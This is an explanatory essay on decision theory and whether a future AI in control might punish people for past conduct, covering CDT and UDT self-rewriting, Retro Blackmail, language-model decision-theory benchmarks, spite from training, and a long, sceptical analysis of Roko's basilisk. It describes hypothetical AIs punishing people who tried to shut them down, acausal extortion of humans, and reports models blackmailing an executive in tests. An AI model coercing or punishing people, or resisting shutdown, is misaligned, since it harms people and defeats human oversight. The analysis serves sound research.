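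An AI that has taken control might still punish old offences. Suppose people tried to shut it down during the second stage, when a policy of punishing was worth 77. A CDT agent would punish them now only if it still gained something by doing so, while a UDT agent would carry out the earlier policy if its prior gave enough weight to people who could read it.

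## Which decision theory would an AI follow?

Whether an AI would punish past offences depends a good deal on the decision theory it follows, which its developers may never choose. The AI might learn one in training, or it might rewrite its own way of making decisions.

### What a CDT agent would rewrite

Soares and Fallenstein consider a CDT agent that will be copied on Tuesday and then play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. If both are still CDT agents when they play, they defect and get 1 each. Suppose the agent can rewrite itself on Monday to cooperate with its copies. The copy inherits the change, so both cooperate and get 2 each. Because rewriting itself causes a better result, a CDT agent would do it.

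If the agent waits until Wednesday, there are two agents, and each can rewrite only itself. Each reasons that its twin's choice doesn't depend on its own, so becoming a cooperator would only lose it a point. Neither changes, and both get 1. The agent's goals are the same on both days, but on Monday a single act could make both versions cooperate.

In other prediction problems, the rewritten agent acts much like a UDT agent towards anyone whose predictions the rewrite can still influence, and like a CDT agent towards everyone else.

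Suppose B in the cheating game follows CDT and can rewrite itself on Monday. If A will inspect B's code on Tuesday and read it with 90% accuracy, becoming a punisher cuts B's expected loss from 9 to 1.3, so B should give up as much as 7.7 to become one. But suppose A copied B's code on Sunday and will rely on that copy. B reasons causally that nothing it does on Monday affects whether A cheats, and that becoming a punisher would add 3 to its losses if A does. B therefore rewrites itself to punish cheaters who read the new code and to let off those who relied on the old code. Whether B punishes A depends on when A got its information about B, even if A cheats much later.

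### The Retro Blackmail problem

Soares and Fallenstein use the Retro Blackmail problem to show how someone could exploit this gap. An honest researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI's original code and can predict perfectly what the AI will do. The researcher can release a computer virus that will do $150 million of damage to each of them unless the AI pays $100 million to stop it. Because the researcher dislikes risk, they will release the virus only if confident that the AI will pay. The AI knows all this and can rewrite itself after the researcher obtains the code but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus.

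The results, in millions of dollars, are:

| | AI would pay | AI would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher releases the virus | AI −100, researcher +100 | AI −150, researcher −150 |
| Researcher holds back | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The researcher predicts the AI by working out what its original code would do, including whether and how it would rewrite itself given the chance. If that code would rewrite itself to refuse, the researcher holds back and the AI loses nothing.

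A CDT agent doesn't make the change, because rewriting itself can't alter the researcher's copy and so it treats the prediction as fixed. Let p be the probability that the researcher releases the virus. An AI that remains willing to pay expects to lose 100p, and one that has bound itself to refuse expects to lose 150p, so refusing looks worse by 50p whatever p is. The original code reasons the same way, so the researcher predicts that the AI will pay, releases the virus and collects $100 million.

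The agent might even pay to stay vulnerable. If it is certain that the original code would leave itself unchanged, it takes p to be 1. It then expects to lose $150 million if someone installs a patch that makes it refuse, and $100 million if nobody does. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would pay $49 million to prevent the patch, because that and the ransom add up to $149 million, which is less than the $150 million it expects to lose with the patch.

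If the researcher were instead going to steal the agent's current code next week, the same patch would cause the researcher to find an AI that refuses. That would save the agent $100 million, so it would pay almost that much for the patch.

An agent that chooses whole policies in advance can still give in to blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of CDT that chooses policies, as UDT does, but counts only their causal effects. It refuses ordinary blackmail but pays in Retro Blackmail, because its choice of policy has no causal effect on what the researcher's copy of the agent does. A UDT agent also considers logical dependence. If its procedure returns "refuse", so does the copy's, and the researcher has no reason to release the virus.

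A more intelligent CDT agent wouldn't necessarily fix this, because by its own standards nothing is wrong. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) suggests that even a superintelligent system could permanently keep weaknesses that rarely matter in ordinary situations. Nobody can yet test this on a superintelligence, but Retro Blackmail shows how such a weakness could survive an agent's attempts to improve itself.

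### Conduct from before the AI existed

Suppose some people tried to prevent an AI from being built. By the time the AI first runs, they have already made their predictions about it and acted on them, so rewriting its own code cannot change what they did. If punishing them would use resources worth 3, a CDT agent would count a policy of punishing them as a loss of 3 and would give up almost that much to keep the policy out of its code. Self-modification therefore gives a CDT agent no acausal reason to punish people for what they did before it first ran.

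The agent could still punish these people to frighten others who might interfere later, which would be ordinary deterrence. It could also adopt a policy of punishing the same people if they obstruct it again after having a chance to read its new code.

A CDT agent might adopt too broad a rule. To do better in future dealings, it could commit to following the policy that was best before it observed anything, because that rule is simpler than one with a cut-off date. But this could also commit it to punishing offences committed before it adopted the rule. A careful agent would exclude those offences, since by its own reckoning it can only lose by including them.

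### Would timeless reasoning arise anyway?

LessWrong users have disagreed about whether a powerful AI would come to use TDT regardless of which decision theory it started with. One argued that most goals give an agent a reason to adopt acausal reasoning only for future dealings. Another replied that an AI might have learned TDT before it became superintelligent, and would then have no reason to give it up. The first user answered that an AI can learn about TDT without following it. That seems right, since a philosopher who defends CDT can explain why a TDT agent takes one box.

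The defender of TDT also thought that a CDT superintelligence might discover that TDT would let it use something like acausal blackmail to exist in a larger share of possible worlds. But a CDT agent gives no weight to benefits that its acts don't cause, so it could understand this scheme completely and still see nothing to gain from it. The defender appealed to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe splits into branches, and argued that a superintelligence would surely take other worlds into account. The sceptic replied that these branches are not the alternatives that TDT compares. Even if a CDT agent believes that all the branches exist, it counts only what its act causes in them.

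A better argument was that TDT agents do well, so any process that selects successful agents should select them. In Topper's simulations, FDT agents did spread when a predictor rewarded their dispositions. Training an AI is also a kind of selection, and it doesn't have to start with a CDT agent deciding what to become.

However, selection works on differences in results. A model that refuses blackmail can do better in training if the blackmailers it meets there can predict that it will refuse. But no model can change what people did before training began, so a model that would punish those people has the same history as one that wouldn't, and punishing them only uses up resources. Selection therefore doesn't directly favour punishing old offences, though a model might learn to punish in cases where punishment works and then apply it too widely.

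The sceptic accepted that someone could build a highly effective AI that reasoned timelessly and approved of its own reasoning, but doubted that this would happen unless someone put the reasoning there. Developers could do this by accident with language models, because they train them on enormous amounts of text, some of which argues for TDT and its successors.

### What language models say they would do

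Researchers measure these views with DTBench, a benchmark based on a 2024 dataset by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues. According to Epoch AI, it contains 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, most of which Oesterheld wrote. Of these, 407 have a correct answer, and random guessing would get 40% of them right. The other 130 are about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box. Anthropic uses the questions with correct answers in an index of "conceptual reasoning", or reasoning about matters where evidence is limited and answers are hard to verify.

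Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives a practical reason for testing a model's decision theory, which is that it could affect how future AI systems deal with copies of themselves and with similar agents.

More capable models tend to prefer the answers of evidential decision theory (EDT) to those of CDT. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) notes that Oesterheld and colleagues first established this trend in 2025, and that Anthropic found it again when it tested Claude Opus 4.7. Researchers who work with DTBench have since reported on LessWrong that the correlation between understanding decision theory and rejecting CDT's answers is 0.97 among Anthropic's models, 0.55 among OpenAI's, and 0.8 across all the models they tested.

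They don't know why. Models that reason better may see more merit in the alternatives to CDT, but LessWrong users have also suggested that the models learned these views from LessWrong itself or from training alongside other agents. For Anthropic's flagship models, release date predicts rejection of CDT as well as capability does, so almost anything that changed steadily from one model to the next could be responsible.

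A model's preference for EDT is also weak evidence that it would punish acausally. EDT and FDT agree on most of DTBench's questions, but they disagree in the cheating game. An ordinary EDT agent updates on the fact that A has cheated. It then expects to lose 10 if it lets A go and 13 if it punishes A, so it lets A go. An updateless version of EDT would choose its policy beforehand and could punish A, as UDT does.

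Cooper examined the questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. Sixteen had confounded wording, such as ones that asked whether Opus agreed with an argument for some theory. Of the other 17, Cooper thinks EDT, updateless EDT and FDT all give the same answer to 13. One resembled Yudkowsky's chewing-gum case, and Opus chose the equivalent of abstaining, which Cooper thinks both EDT and FDT would reject. Ordinary EDT disagrees with the updateless theories on only two. Most of Opus's departures were therefore not signs of updateless reasoning.

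A commenter quoted in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* adds that the difference between FDT and updateless EDT may be overblown, because the commenter knows of no case where the two clearly differ. Whether a model is updateless matters much more for predicting punishment than which of these two theories it favors.

Models often say they prefer FDT when asked directly. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred it 100 times out of 100. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal poll, found that all the major models took one box in Newcomb's problem. But another LessWrong user found that Fable takes both boxes under a default wording and one box when told to ignore what most philosophers think. FDT recommends one box under either wording, so a model can name FDT every time it is asked and still not always follow it.

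Training can also change these views. The Kimi experiment gave Kimi K2.6 further reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, and then asked it 1,000 times which decision theory was correct. It was 3.4 times as likely as before to choose CDT. The increase is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the experiment covered only one model, and CDT could still be a minority view if few answers favored it before the training. When Kimi rejected CDT, it mostly preferred FDT or UDT to EDT.

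### How language models act

Kundu and colleagues tested behavior more directly by having nine models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and sampled each decision ten times. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

Suppose the other player makes the same choice as you with probability b and otherwise defects. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is worth 2b and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when b is above one half. Six of the nine models behaved roughly as if they made this calculation. They defected at 0% similarity, cooperated more as similarity rose, and always cooperated once it reached a threshold between 60% and 80%. Kimi K2.6 was one of the six, which fits its stated preference for theories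 other than CDT.

Three models were exceptions. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100% similarity, and tended to reason, as a CDT agent would, that it couldn't control what a separate player did. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but less as similarity rose further, and eventually not at all. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every level of similarity.

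In their written reasoning, the models nearly always considered their own payoff and seldom mentioned the players' total welfare, so they weren't cooperating out of kindness. As similarity rose, they more often argued that similar reasoners will make the same choice, in up to 96% of cases.

Many models were poor at judging whether the similarity was real. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to scores that supposedly came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognized that these scores were meaningless, but at a score of 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Three models, including Gemini, sometimes cooperated after learning only that a similarity score existed and was unavailable.

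Kundu and colleagues also computed real similarity scores from pairs of models' answers to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions. The answers differed so much that the models almost always defected, and their average payoff was 1.02. When the models instead rated their own similarity after reading each other's answers and explanations, they gave much higher ratings, and their average payoff rose to 1.62.

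That mistake happened to benefit both players, but a similar mistake about punishment could be harmful. An AI that wrongly believed people had predicted its policy might carry out punishments that had never deterred anyone, and it would gain nothing even by UDT's standards.

These experiments don't test acausal punishment. A player in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma can only cooperate or defect, and it chooses before it sees what the other player did. Following TDT is enough to make it cooperate with a twin. In the punishment case, B has to decide whether to accept a loss to punish A after A has already cheated, and there TDT and UDT lead to different choices.

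In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail tests, models threatened an executive to change what he would do next. This is causal coercion, which a CDT agent could also use, so the tests aren't evidence that an AI would punish acausally.

A direct test could put a model in B's place just after A has cheated. The researchers would tell the model that punishing A will lower its own payoff by 3, that nobody will ever find out, and that A had predicted its response with a stated accuracy, which they would vary. A model following UDT should punish A only when the accuracy is above about 0.57, and a model following CDT should never punish A. A retributive model might punish A even if A had only been guessing.

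### Training that could produce spite

An AI might also punish people because training had made it want to. Macé and colleagues describe several ways training could produce spite, an intrinsic motive to frustrate others' preferences. They don't claim that any AI has become spiteful in these ways.

Training that repeatedly selects agents for relative performance could favour those that want to hurt their rivals. Suppose developers keep only the agent with the highest score, and an agent with 8 points is losing to a rival with 10. If it can give up 1 point to make its rival lose 4, it wins 7 to 6, although both end up with less. Training on games in which one side's gain is always the other's loss could have a similar effect.

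Training could also favour spite as a commitment device that makes others give way. Macé and colleagues think games like Chicken could encourage this. An AI might instead copy people who retaliate even when they gain nothing, or learn to punish for good reasons and then punish in situations where those reasons no longer apply.

Training might also fail to discourage extreme punishments. Suppose agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a single defection forever. If nobody defects during training, nobody carries out the punishment, so its severity never lowers anyone's score. Developers would see only cooperation until someone defected after deployment. Macé and colleagues add that a model may learn a simple desire to punish more easily than it learns how to calculate when punishment is useful.

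Macé and colleagues suggest that developers score agents on absolute performance, replace some of the competitive games, and remove examples of pointless retaliation from the data that models imitate. Developers could also search for situations that provoke spite and penalize it there. But they would still want an AI to punish some uncooperative behaviour, so they would need to distinguish useful punishment from spite. An AI that others see as less spiteful might also get worse deals from them, although Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small because others may know little about the AI's preferences.

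These measures might not last. Macé and colleagues are unsure whether motives that form early in training would survive in an AI that ends up with goals its developers didn't intend. If a desire for retribution did survive, even a CDT agent might punish people for what they did before it existed.

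## Could a future AI punish people for what they did before it existed?

An AI that didn't value retribution would need an acausal reason to punish people for what they did before it existed. The best-known argument that it would have one is a thought experiment called Roko's basilisk. The idea has distressed some readers, but the argument has serious gaps. The most important is that nobody today can distinguish a future AI that would carry out a threat to punish them from one that wouldn't, so the AI would gain nothing by carrying it out.

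### What Roko argued

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko wrote about a kind of AI that Yudkowsky hoped people could build. It would act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer. Such an AI could prevent a lot of suffering, so it would want to have been built as early as possible.

Roko suggested that the AI might therefore have committed itself to punishing people who knew about the risk of human extinction and could have given money to reduce it, but gave less than all their disposable income. Anyone who foresaw the punishment would have a reason to give more. He thought the AI would particularly target people who had considered this argument, because they were the most likely to have predicted its behaviour.

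Suppose the AI would prevent 100,000 deaths a day, and the threat would bring its arrival forward by one day. An AI that only added up benefits and harms might accept severely punishing a few hundred donors in exchange. Roko thought this would be unjust, but in a very utilitarian way.

Roko meant his argument as an objection to building such AI. Rob Bensinger's *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* (2015) quotes a commenter who said that threats of torture would bring a mob to the gates of Yudkowsky's institute, not more donations. Roko answered that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". He wanted an AI designed so that it couldn't threaten people who were trying to reduce the risk.

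Many later accounts wrongly say that Roko urged people to help build the AI. Bensinger attributes this mistake to a confusion about conditionals. "If we build this AI, it will punish people who didn't donate" could be a reason to donate, but it could equally be a reason not to build the AI.

### Alice and Bob

A simpler story shows what the argument requires. Alice lives before Bob, but she knows his program exactly and is certain that he will exist. The program does things Alice likes if she has left Bob a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. Alice can see this in the code, so she has a reason to leave the money even though Bob can't do anything yet.

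If Bob followed CDT, he wouldn't punish her. Alice could read that in his code too, so she would keep her money.

Bob is in the same position as B in the cheating game, with a reading accuracy of 1. Roko used TDT to explain why Bob would follow through, but Bob would have to be updateless, or close to it, as in that game.

Bob must also be able to exist without Alice's help. Otherwise, if she refused, he would never exist to punish her. An AI could therefore punish people for not helping only if it turned out not to need their help. It would punish them because, according to its prior, their help would have made it more likely to exist or brought it about sooner.

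Unlike Alice, real people can't read the code of an AI that nobody has written, and they don't know which AI, if any, will exist.

### The ban and what followed

Yudkowsky replied angrily, deleted the post and banned the subject from LessWrong for about five years. Roko had mentioned that one person at Yudkowsky's institute was having terrible nightmares about the idea. In his reply, Yudkowsky also objected that people should ignore blackmail of this kind, and that an AI could have a motive to follow through only if people thought about it in far more detail than anyone probably could.

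In 2014 he said he had never thought Roko was right. He had worried that some variant of the idea might work, and thought no one would benefit from being exposed to it. The wiki article *Roko's basilisk* quotes him as putting the probability that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping to create it at about zero. He added that if he had expected some design to do that, he would have built a different AI. He also called removing the post "a huge mistake". But according to the same article, he didn't consider open discussion of acausal trade with superintelligences to be provably safe.

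The ban drew attention to the idea and kept the people who knew most about it from explaining what they thought. Outsiders guessed, and many concluded that LessWrong users believed the argument. A 2014 *Slate* article described them as "freaked out". Bensinger replies that other users promptly rejected the argument, and that the sites reporting that people used it to raise money never cite an example.

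It has frightened a few people all the same. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a LessWrong moderator writes that about once a month the site gets a new user who is worried about Roko's basilisk or something like it. Other users explain why they needn't worry, and the newcomer often responds with a special case that the explanation didn't cover.

### An AI that doesn't care about people

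Roko's own version is the easiest to dismiss, since an AI that cared about people would be reluctant to torture them, and its designers could choose a different design. Later versions don't assume the AI is benevolent. It might want only to make paperclips, but it can't make any until it exists, so it would prefer that people had built it sooner. In these versions, it punishes people who foresaw this and didn't help, or who tried to stop it.

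One LessWrong user defended a version like this in a long post, some time after Critch published his ideas about acausal norms in 2023. The user had earlier asked on the site for a single clear reason not to worry. The post and the answers to that question cover most of the arguments on both sides.

Many of the people concerned would be dead before the AI arrived, so in this version it would punish simulated copies of them. This is a threat only to someone who cares what happens to copies or thinks they might already be one. One respondent said that a record of the person's brain would have to survive, the AI would have to think a copy worth running, and it would have to prefer punishing the copy to any other use of the same resources. The respondent put the chance at about one in ten billion, give or take a factor of a hundred.

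The questioner thought that acting on the threat would almost certainly change the odds of something significant by more than one in a thousand, partly because the copies wouldn't need to be exact. Neither figure comes from a calculation. The difficulty of copying people also doesn't apply to those still alive when the AI arrives, so the case against the threat has to depend on the AI's motive.

### Punishing can't change the past

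Once the AI exists, nothing it does can change when it was created. Commenters raised this objection immediately in 2010, and it is decisive for an AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT), even one that can rewrite its own code.

The reply is that an updateless AI would judge the whole policy by its prior. The questioner added that such an AI might care about the share of possible worlds in which it exists, and could see a policy of punishment as a way to increase it.

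This makes the threat depend on two unusual features of the AI. It would have to be updateless about events that happened before it existed, which training doesn't directly reward. It would also need a prior under which its own existence is uncertain. An AI whose prior made its existence certain would see no benefit in making itself more likely to exist, although it might still value having been created earlier. Nobody can rule out an AI with both features, so this objection makes the threat less likely but doesn't eliminate it.

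### Pretending works just as well

Yudkowsky gave a better objection in 2014. An AI that gains from people's fear of punishment does best if they are afraid and it then punishes no one. It has a reason to follow through only if people would respond differently to an AI that would really punish them than to one that was only pretending.

Suppose a thousand people hear about the threat and ten are frightened into helping. If they can't tell an AI that would punish from one that only pretends it would, either kind gets ten helpers. The one that punishes then has to punish the other 990 and gains nothing by it. If the fear spread until 500 people helped, either kind would get 500 helpers. So being frightened by the basilisk doesn't by itself give an AI a reason to punish anyone.

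The break-even formula from the cheating game shows how much insight people would need. Let h be what the AI loses when someone who could have helped doesn't, and let c be the cost of punishing that person. Suppose people can predict whether the AI would follow through slightly better than by guessing, so that r = 0.5 + ε. The AI's average gain from being a real punisher is then

2εh − (0.5 − ε)c,

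which is positive only when

c < 4εh / (1 − 2ε).

| Reading accuracy | ε | Punishing must cost less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 50% of h |
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 4.1% of h |
| 0.501 | 0.001 | 0.4% of h |
| 0.500001 | 0.000001 | 0.0004% of h |
| 0.5 | 0 | Nothing |

If people are only guessing, no positive cost is low enough.

The formula overstates the case for punishing, because it assumes that everyone who believes the AI would really punish them will help it. Most people who hear about the basilisk seem to do nothing. Suppose that out of a thousand people, eleven would help an AI that would really punish and ten would help one that was only pretending. Really punishing then gains the AI one more person's help, worth h, but it has to punish the 989 people who don't help. This is worthwhile only if punishing each of them costs less than about 0.1% of h.

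### Could anyone read such an AI?

The questioner compared the situation to Newcomb's problem, with the AI as the one choosing and the frightened human as Omega, who predicts the choice beforehand. The comparison is right, and it shows how well the human would have to predict the AI for the threat to work. Omega is a nearly perfect predictor, while a person thinking about the basilisk has only a vague description of a machine that doesn't exist yet.

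A future AI might learn a lot about people who lived before it from their messages and other records, but this doesn't raise r, which measures how well those people could predict the AI. Good records might help an AI find the people it wanted to punish without giving it any reason to punish them.

The gap is even wider when the supposed punisher is in another possible world. In an earlier LessWrong discussion, *is acausal extortion possible*, one commenter argued that the barriers to knowledge are severe because people don't even know that other possible worlds exist, let alone what is happening in them.

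The best answer to this is that people may not need to understand the whole AI. According to the post, most of a superintelligent mind has no bearing on whether it punishes anyone, and the part that does is a short argument that a human can follow and the AI will also go through. The questioner compared this to chess, where people can't predict a strong program's exact moves but can be fairly sure that it would give up a pawn rather than a queen.

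The comparison with a chess program supports less than the questioner wanted. We can reasonably expect that most AIs would prefer existing to not existing, and so would have liked people's help. It doesn't follow that they would use resources to punish people who didn't help. If simple reasoning about what a chess program values is reliable, we can also expect that a paperclip maximiser won't give up paperclips for nothing.

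An AI could also go through the short argument, as a human would, and then decide, for reasons the human never thought of, not to punish. The post's answer is that if the AI has good grounds to discard the argument, any human who found it convincing must have been mistaken. That seems right, but it concedes the objection, because someone who finds the argument convincing still can't tell whether an AI would act on it.

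To make progress, one commenter proposed writing the reasoning out as a program: an agent that tries to maximise its utility and somehow comes to believe that a distant agent is blackmailing it. A reader could then check every step, including how the agent knows what the blackmailer would do. That step is easy in the Alice and Bob story because Alice is given the code.

The problem of working out what a future AI would do is the same as the problem of telling an AI that would punish from one that only pretends it would. This problem makes up most of the case against the basilisk, and it applies whatever the AI's goal is and even if the AI is updateless.

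### What if punishing is almost free?

A superintelligence might have so many resources that punishing someone would take a negligible share of them. If c is a trillionth of h, a policy of punishing is worthwhile when ε is more than about one part in four trillion. It may seem that somebody must have at least that much insight.

But a hint this faint could as easily lead people to work against the AI as to help it, which would in effect make ε negative. The AI would then do worse by being an AI that really punishes, however little it gives up to carry out each punishment.

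The AI could also limit its punishments, as well as its promises, to people it later finds had been able to read it. It would then not punish someone who had only read about the thought experiment.

One respondent recalled somebody asking Soares whether an AI could become so sure of this that the remaining chance fell below one in 10²⁴. Soares reportedly answered, "Flatly: yes." He had made a similar claim about promises. His answer is still a guess, and if it is too confident, an AI might keep some tiny motive to punish people who had studied its actual design in detail before it ran. It wouldn't follow that the AI had a motive to punish people who had only worried about AIs in general.

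The loss h may be tiny as well. One person's donation or career rarely affects when a technology arrives, and if h is small, a small c is not negligible by comparison. The questioner replied that an AI would care about even a tiny change in its chance of controlling a universe. Another user pointed out that whichever AI lost that chance as a result would care too.

### Refusing to be moved

People could also refuse to give in, as the countess could with the baron. Yudkowsky recommended this in 2010. In the comment the wiki article quotes, he claims that under his kind of decision theory, rational agents should ignore blackmail. Nobody has proved that, and the baron could be just as stubborn.

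The AI is in a weaker position than the baron, however. The countess could at least receive his letter and watch how he behaved. Before an AI exists, its future stubbornness is another thing people can't detect, so they can't respond to it and the AI gains nothing from it.

People can still refuse the threat after thinking about it at length, though the questioner worried that it was too late. They don't need to have committed to refusing before they first heard of the basilisk. The threat can benefit an AI only by changing what someone does, so if a person carries on as before, it hasn't worked on them. One respondent said that everyone can still choose whether to act on thoughts of acausal extortion, and that acting on them helps create an incentive for it.

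Giving in may also attract further demands. Another respondent compared it to Danegeld, the money English kings paid Viking raiders to leave, which gave the raiders a reason to come back. An agent that yields to the first threat it imagines is a promising target for any other blackmailer who can predict that it will yield.

Refusing to give in to the threat would matter more if people and an AI could each work out how the other would decide. As things are, refusal is mainly a practical rule for someone who can't find the mistake in a frightening argument.

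### Which AI would people be obeying?

Even someone who wanted to obey would have trouble knowing what to do. A respondent imagined two possible AIs, A and B, that hate each other. A punishes people who didn't help create it, and B punishes people who helped create A, so helping A is safe only if A is the one that comes to exist.

Suppose there are ten possible AIs, each with a 5% chance of existing, and each would punish anyone who hadn't helped it in particular. Helping one of them removes a 5% risk. But other possible AIs might punish only people who had helped a competitor. If the chance that one of these comes to exist is more than 5%, helping increases the total risk, and nobody has any idea what that chance is.

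The questioner replied that these possibilities aren't equally likely. The simple threat, "help to create me", is also the one most people have heard of, which might make it a natural focus for AIs and people who can't communicate with each other. AIs that don't care about humans might also cooperate with each other and punish anyone who had held back AI development in general.

But being famous among humans probably has little effect on which AI they build. A deeper problem is that the members of the proposed alliance would be competing for the same future, so anything that makes one of them more likely makes another less likely. An AI that arrives late may exist only because somebody delayed an earlier project, and so have benefited from the people the alliance would punish. And AIs that don't share human values may not have much in common with each other.

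This is the most useful objection after the problem of reading the AI. An AI might still punish people, but the objection shows that they have no reliable way to make punishment less likely by obeying. An AI that understands this has even less reason to expect a threat to get it the help it wanted.

Another respondent considered the people who would build the AI. Each might feel forced to help build a punishing AI because they expect others to build it anyway, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. But this would happen only if they had somehow already agreed that their AI would punish people, which is a strange thing to agree on. The questioner feared instead that an AI would become a punisher through its own reasoning, without anyone choosing this. In that case, we still have to ask what it would gain by punishing.

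### Would other agents object?

If Critch is right about acausal norms, many agents might disapprove of extortion, and an AI that wanted to get along with them would avoid it. The post called this one of the most important reasons for doubt. It suggested that an AI might expect to lose a millionth of its resources to another superintelligence that objected to torturing people, in which case it should punish people only if the policy gained it more than that. When punishing people takes almost no resources, the expected loss from even a small chance of being found out can easily exceed the resources spent on the punishment.

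The post's reply was that norms may protect only those who can take part in making them. People treat other animals in ways they would never accept for themselves, partly because animals can't argue or bargain with them, and superintelligences might regard people similarly. The AIs that object might also be too few or too far away to matter.

That reply has some force, but an AI unsure what other agents would tolerate could avoid the risk by ignoring humans. Norms are at most a modest extra reason for the AI not to punish, and the case against the basilisk doesn't depend on them.

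### Pascal's mugging

Some people accept most of these objections and still worry, because the threatened harm is so large that even a very small chance of it seems to outweigh everything else. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue.

In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money tomorrow. When Pascal doubts him, the mugger replies that if there is even one chance in a thousand that he is honest, a return of 2,000 times the money would make handing over the wallet a good bet. He keeps raising the offer until Pascal gives him the wallet for a promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days.

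The same reasoning applies to threats. If the chance that a threat is real is p, the harm is H and the demand is d, giving in looks worthwhile whenever pH is greater than d. A blackmailer can raise H just by describing a worse harm, so unless p falls at least as fast as H rises, an agent that reasons this way will hand over anything it has to someone who describes a large enough harm.

One remedy is to limit how much any single outcome can count. Another is to treat a claim as less likely the more extravagant it is. Many people also point out that the mugger might just as well reward Pascal for refusing, or rob him again because he paid.

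The questioner argued that the basilisk differs from the mugger because the opposite possibilities don't cancel out. Many people expect a superintelligence to exist some day, and it probably would prefer existing to not existing, whereas there is no particular reason to believe in a mugger with magical powers. This is a fair distinction, but the decision depends on how much obeying changes the chance of harm. If an AI would hurt someone whatever they did, that is no reason to obey it. If p₁ is the chance of punishment for someone who refuses and p₂ is the chance for someone who obeys, only (p₁ − p₂)H counts in favour of obeying. Given rival AIs and the ease of pretending, no one has a good reason to think this difference is large, or even positive.

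The post's other complaint was that LessWrong users agree that the basilisk doesn't work but disagree about why, and that none of their objections is conclusive. But the threat works only if all the objections fail. The AI has to exist, be updateless about its own past, be readable by the people it threatens, and prefer punishing them to pretending it will. Those people also have to know which AI to help. Someone can have doubts about each objection and still think it very unlikely that they all fail.

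The post reached the opposite conclusion. It assumed a 0.1% chance that the basilisk was real and argued that, because nothing matters more than avoiding a sufficiently painful punishment, a rational person who had already thought deeply about it would try to speed up AI. A commenter replied that a harm should outweigh everything else only if it is likely enough as well as bad enough, and that most people who worry about AI think it is more likely to kill them than to torture them.

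A paperclip maximiser that used people's atoms as raw material would take them from those who had helped to build it as readily as from anyone else. Someone who sped up its creation to escape the basilisk would therefore increase a more plausible danger to themselves and everyone else.
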